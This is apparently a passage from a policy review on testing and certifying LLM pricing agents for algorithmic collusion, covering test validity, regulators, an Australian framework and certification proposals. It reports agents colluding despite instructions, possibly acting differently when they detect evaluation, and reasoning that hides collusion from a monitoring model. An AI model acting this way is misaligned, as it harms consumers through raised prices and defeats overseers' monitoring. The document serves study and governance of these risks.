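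### Whether the test resembles the market

A test is valid to the extent that its result predicts what happens in use. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat validity as the central problem in testing groups of agents. They recommend exposing the system to real consequences in stages and combining several kinds of evidence, such as simulations, records of real use and deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

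*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper discussed below, lists uncertain demand, unequal costs, concern for reputation and regulatory oversight among the features that simulated markets leave out. But it argues that simplification probably makes collusion look less likely than it is, because real markets also have stable competitors and predictable seasons, which help sellers coordinate.

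That reply omits the features that work against collusion. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, a competitor that entered and left at random reduced collusion more than any other change they tried, and in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* collusion did not persist when the sellers' costs differed. A simple market may therefore overstate or understate collusion, depending on the real market it represents. A tester can add the most important missing features one at a time and see whether each raises or lowers collusion.

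A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Reid and colleagues describe a check for this, in which the tester changes only the prompt's description of the agent's situation. One version might describe an evaluation, another real use, and another a setting that nobody is monitoring. If prices differ between versions, the laboratory result is a poor guide to the real market. The check will miss a difference in behaviour if the model does not treat the description as true.

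Models clearly recognise the economic problem. Lee's prompt mentions neither coordination nor undercutting, yet the sellers' notes refer to collusion in 23 percent of rounds for Gemini, 21 percent for Claude and 34 percent for DeepSeek. These notes don't prove that the models took the market for an experiment, but a unit cost of exactly 1.00 and a price ceiling of 5.00 look more like figures from a textbook exercise than from a real shop. As a precaution, evaluators can multiply every price and cost by the same non-round number, which leaves the economics unchanged. If Gemini still opened at a round number, or if prices did not rise in proportion, part of the original result would be due to the numbers in the prompt.

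A valid test result can go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test with a handful of competitors and six months later faces dozens, whose strategies have changed. Agents that pass the test help to change the market once they are in use, which makes the test less accurate. Reid and colleagues suggest updating the simulated population regularly and comparing each agent with its earlier behaviour, which shows whether the agent has changed even if its surroundings have too.

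### Developers, platforms and regulators

Only a model's developer can test it before anyone outside the company has it. The developer can probably also get access to competitors' models, since Lee, a researcher at one university, ran four companies' models through their ordinary paid interfaces. But the developer lacks the rest of each competing product, such as its prompt, memory and price data. It may also lack a reason to look for collusion. Reid and colleagues note that collusion, unlike most failures of AI agents, usually benefits the firm that deploys the agent, and that firm is the developer's customer.

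The operator of a marketplace sees every public price on it and may decide which sellers meet. As Arslan and colleagues did in their simulation, it could reshuffle sellers in one part of the marketplace and keep them together in another, then compare the real prices. It can also act on the result by excluding agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes three levels of exclusion: confining an agent to low-value dealings under closer scrutiny, suspending it for a time, and banning it permanently. But an operator that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when prices are high, and any operator sees the market only after the agents have entered it.

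Competition authorities, unlike developers and academics, can generally require firms under investigation to hand over documents and data. A joint test would also need working copies of several competitors' programs, with their prompts and memories, kept where no competitor could inspect another's. Such a test could do harm if it let the firms learn how their rivals' software responds.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports what it calls first steps in the law, but these concern enforcement rather than testing. California's 2025 law protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy, and the Federal Trade Commission has investigated pricing algorithms, including Amazon's. Making lawsuits easier to bring could still encourage firms to test, because a firm that might have to defend its prices in court has a reason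 to find out how its software behaves with other firms' software.

### The Australian framework

The Gradient Institute wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026. The report sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may run them under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no authority over them all. An online marketplace with competing pricing agents belongs to the second group.

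In such a marketplace, no participant can test the whole system alone, because each controls only its own agent. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. They suggest that the marketplace's rules should require every participant to take part in tests, and that the operator should provide a shared, sealed-off test environment. Where this isn't possible, a firm can test its agent with simulated competitors, including copies of itself, but the result depends on how well the firm has guessed what the real competitors are like.

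The framework also proposes monitoring the whole market after release. In its example, the operator notices matching price rises and automatically suspends the agents involved. This would stop some colluding agents, but it would also suspend the agents of honest sellers who raised their prices together because a shared supplier raised its own. It would be better to respond to matching price rises by running one of the tests from the previous section.

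The framework is not binding. It makes no policy recommendations, and its publication does not commit the Australian government to anything. It is most useful for showing where no one is responsible. On the open internet, there is no operator to require a joint test or monitor the whole population of agents, and Reid and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem that no single firm can solve. In mid-2026, the companies they consulted rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, so there may still be time to set up shared tests before such connections become common.

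### Certification before use

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that AI agents that reason step by step should need a certificate before they make decisions that affect markets. Such agents would be presumed to collude, and a firm that wanted to use one would have to show that the agent does not undermine competition, based on its behaviour in representative situations.

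The argument rests on experiments with DeepSeek-R1 in the pricing game. The agents tended to collude even when the prompt told them not to. The researchers could also steer the agents' reasoning towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model that read the reasoning could not detect the difference. The paper concludes that neither a firm's instructions nor an agent's written reasoning can show whether the agent will collude, so its behaviour is the only evidence left. This adds to Lee and Park's findings because here a second model did read the reasoning. But because the researchers deliberately altered the agents, the result shows that reasoning can hide collusion but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

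People may lawfully watch a competitor's price and follow it, so one could object that software should be free to do the same. The paper answers that the law tolerates tacit collusion because it is hard for people to sustain and hard for courts to prove, and that AI agents remove the first difficulty. That is a reasonable case for treating software differently, but it doesn't justify presuming that every reasoning agent colludes, since the models tested so far differ widely and some lose money by pricing below cost.

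Deciding what the certificate would cover is harder. Lee's Claude sellers earned much less with DeepSeek sellers than among themselves, so a single score for Claude would be wrong in at least one of these markets. A certificate would have to name the population, prompt, memory and number of sellers tested, and it would be of little use for a market that differed much from these. The paper describes a comprehensive certificate as something researchers still have to develop.

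Developers also update their models, which raises the question of whether a certificate should carry over to the new version. Idowu and colleagues ask a similar question about sanctions: whether a developer could escape one by changing 1 percent of a model's parameters and releasing it under a new name. Retesting small models after every change is affordable. At Lee's prices, running a new version with three copies of each of nine competitors would cost less than $100. A rule would still have to specify which changes require a new test, and whether a certified firm must retest when only a competitor has changed its model.
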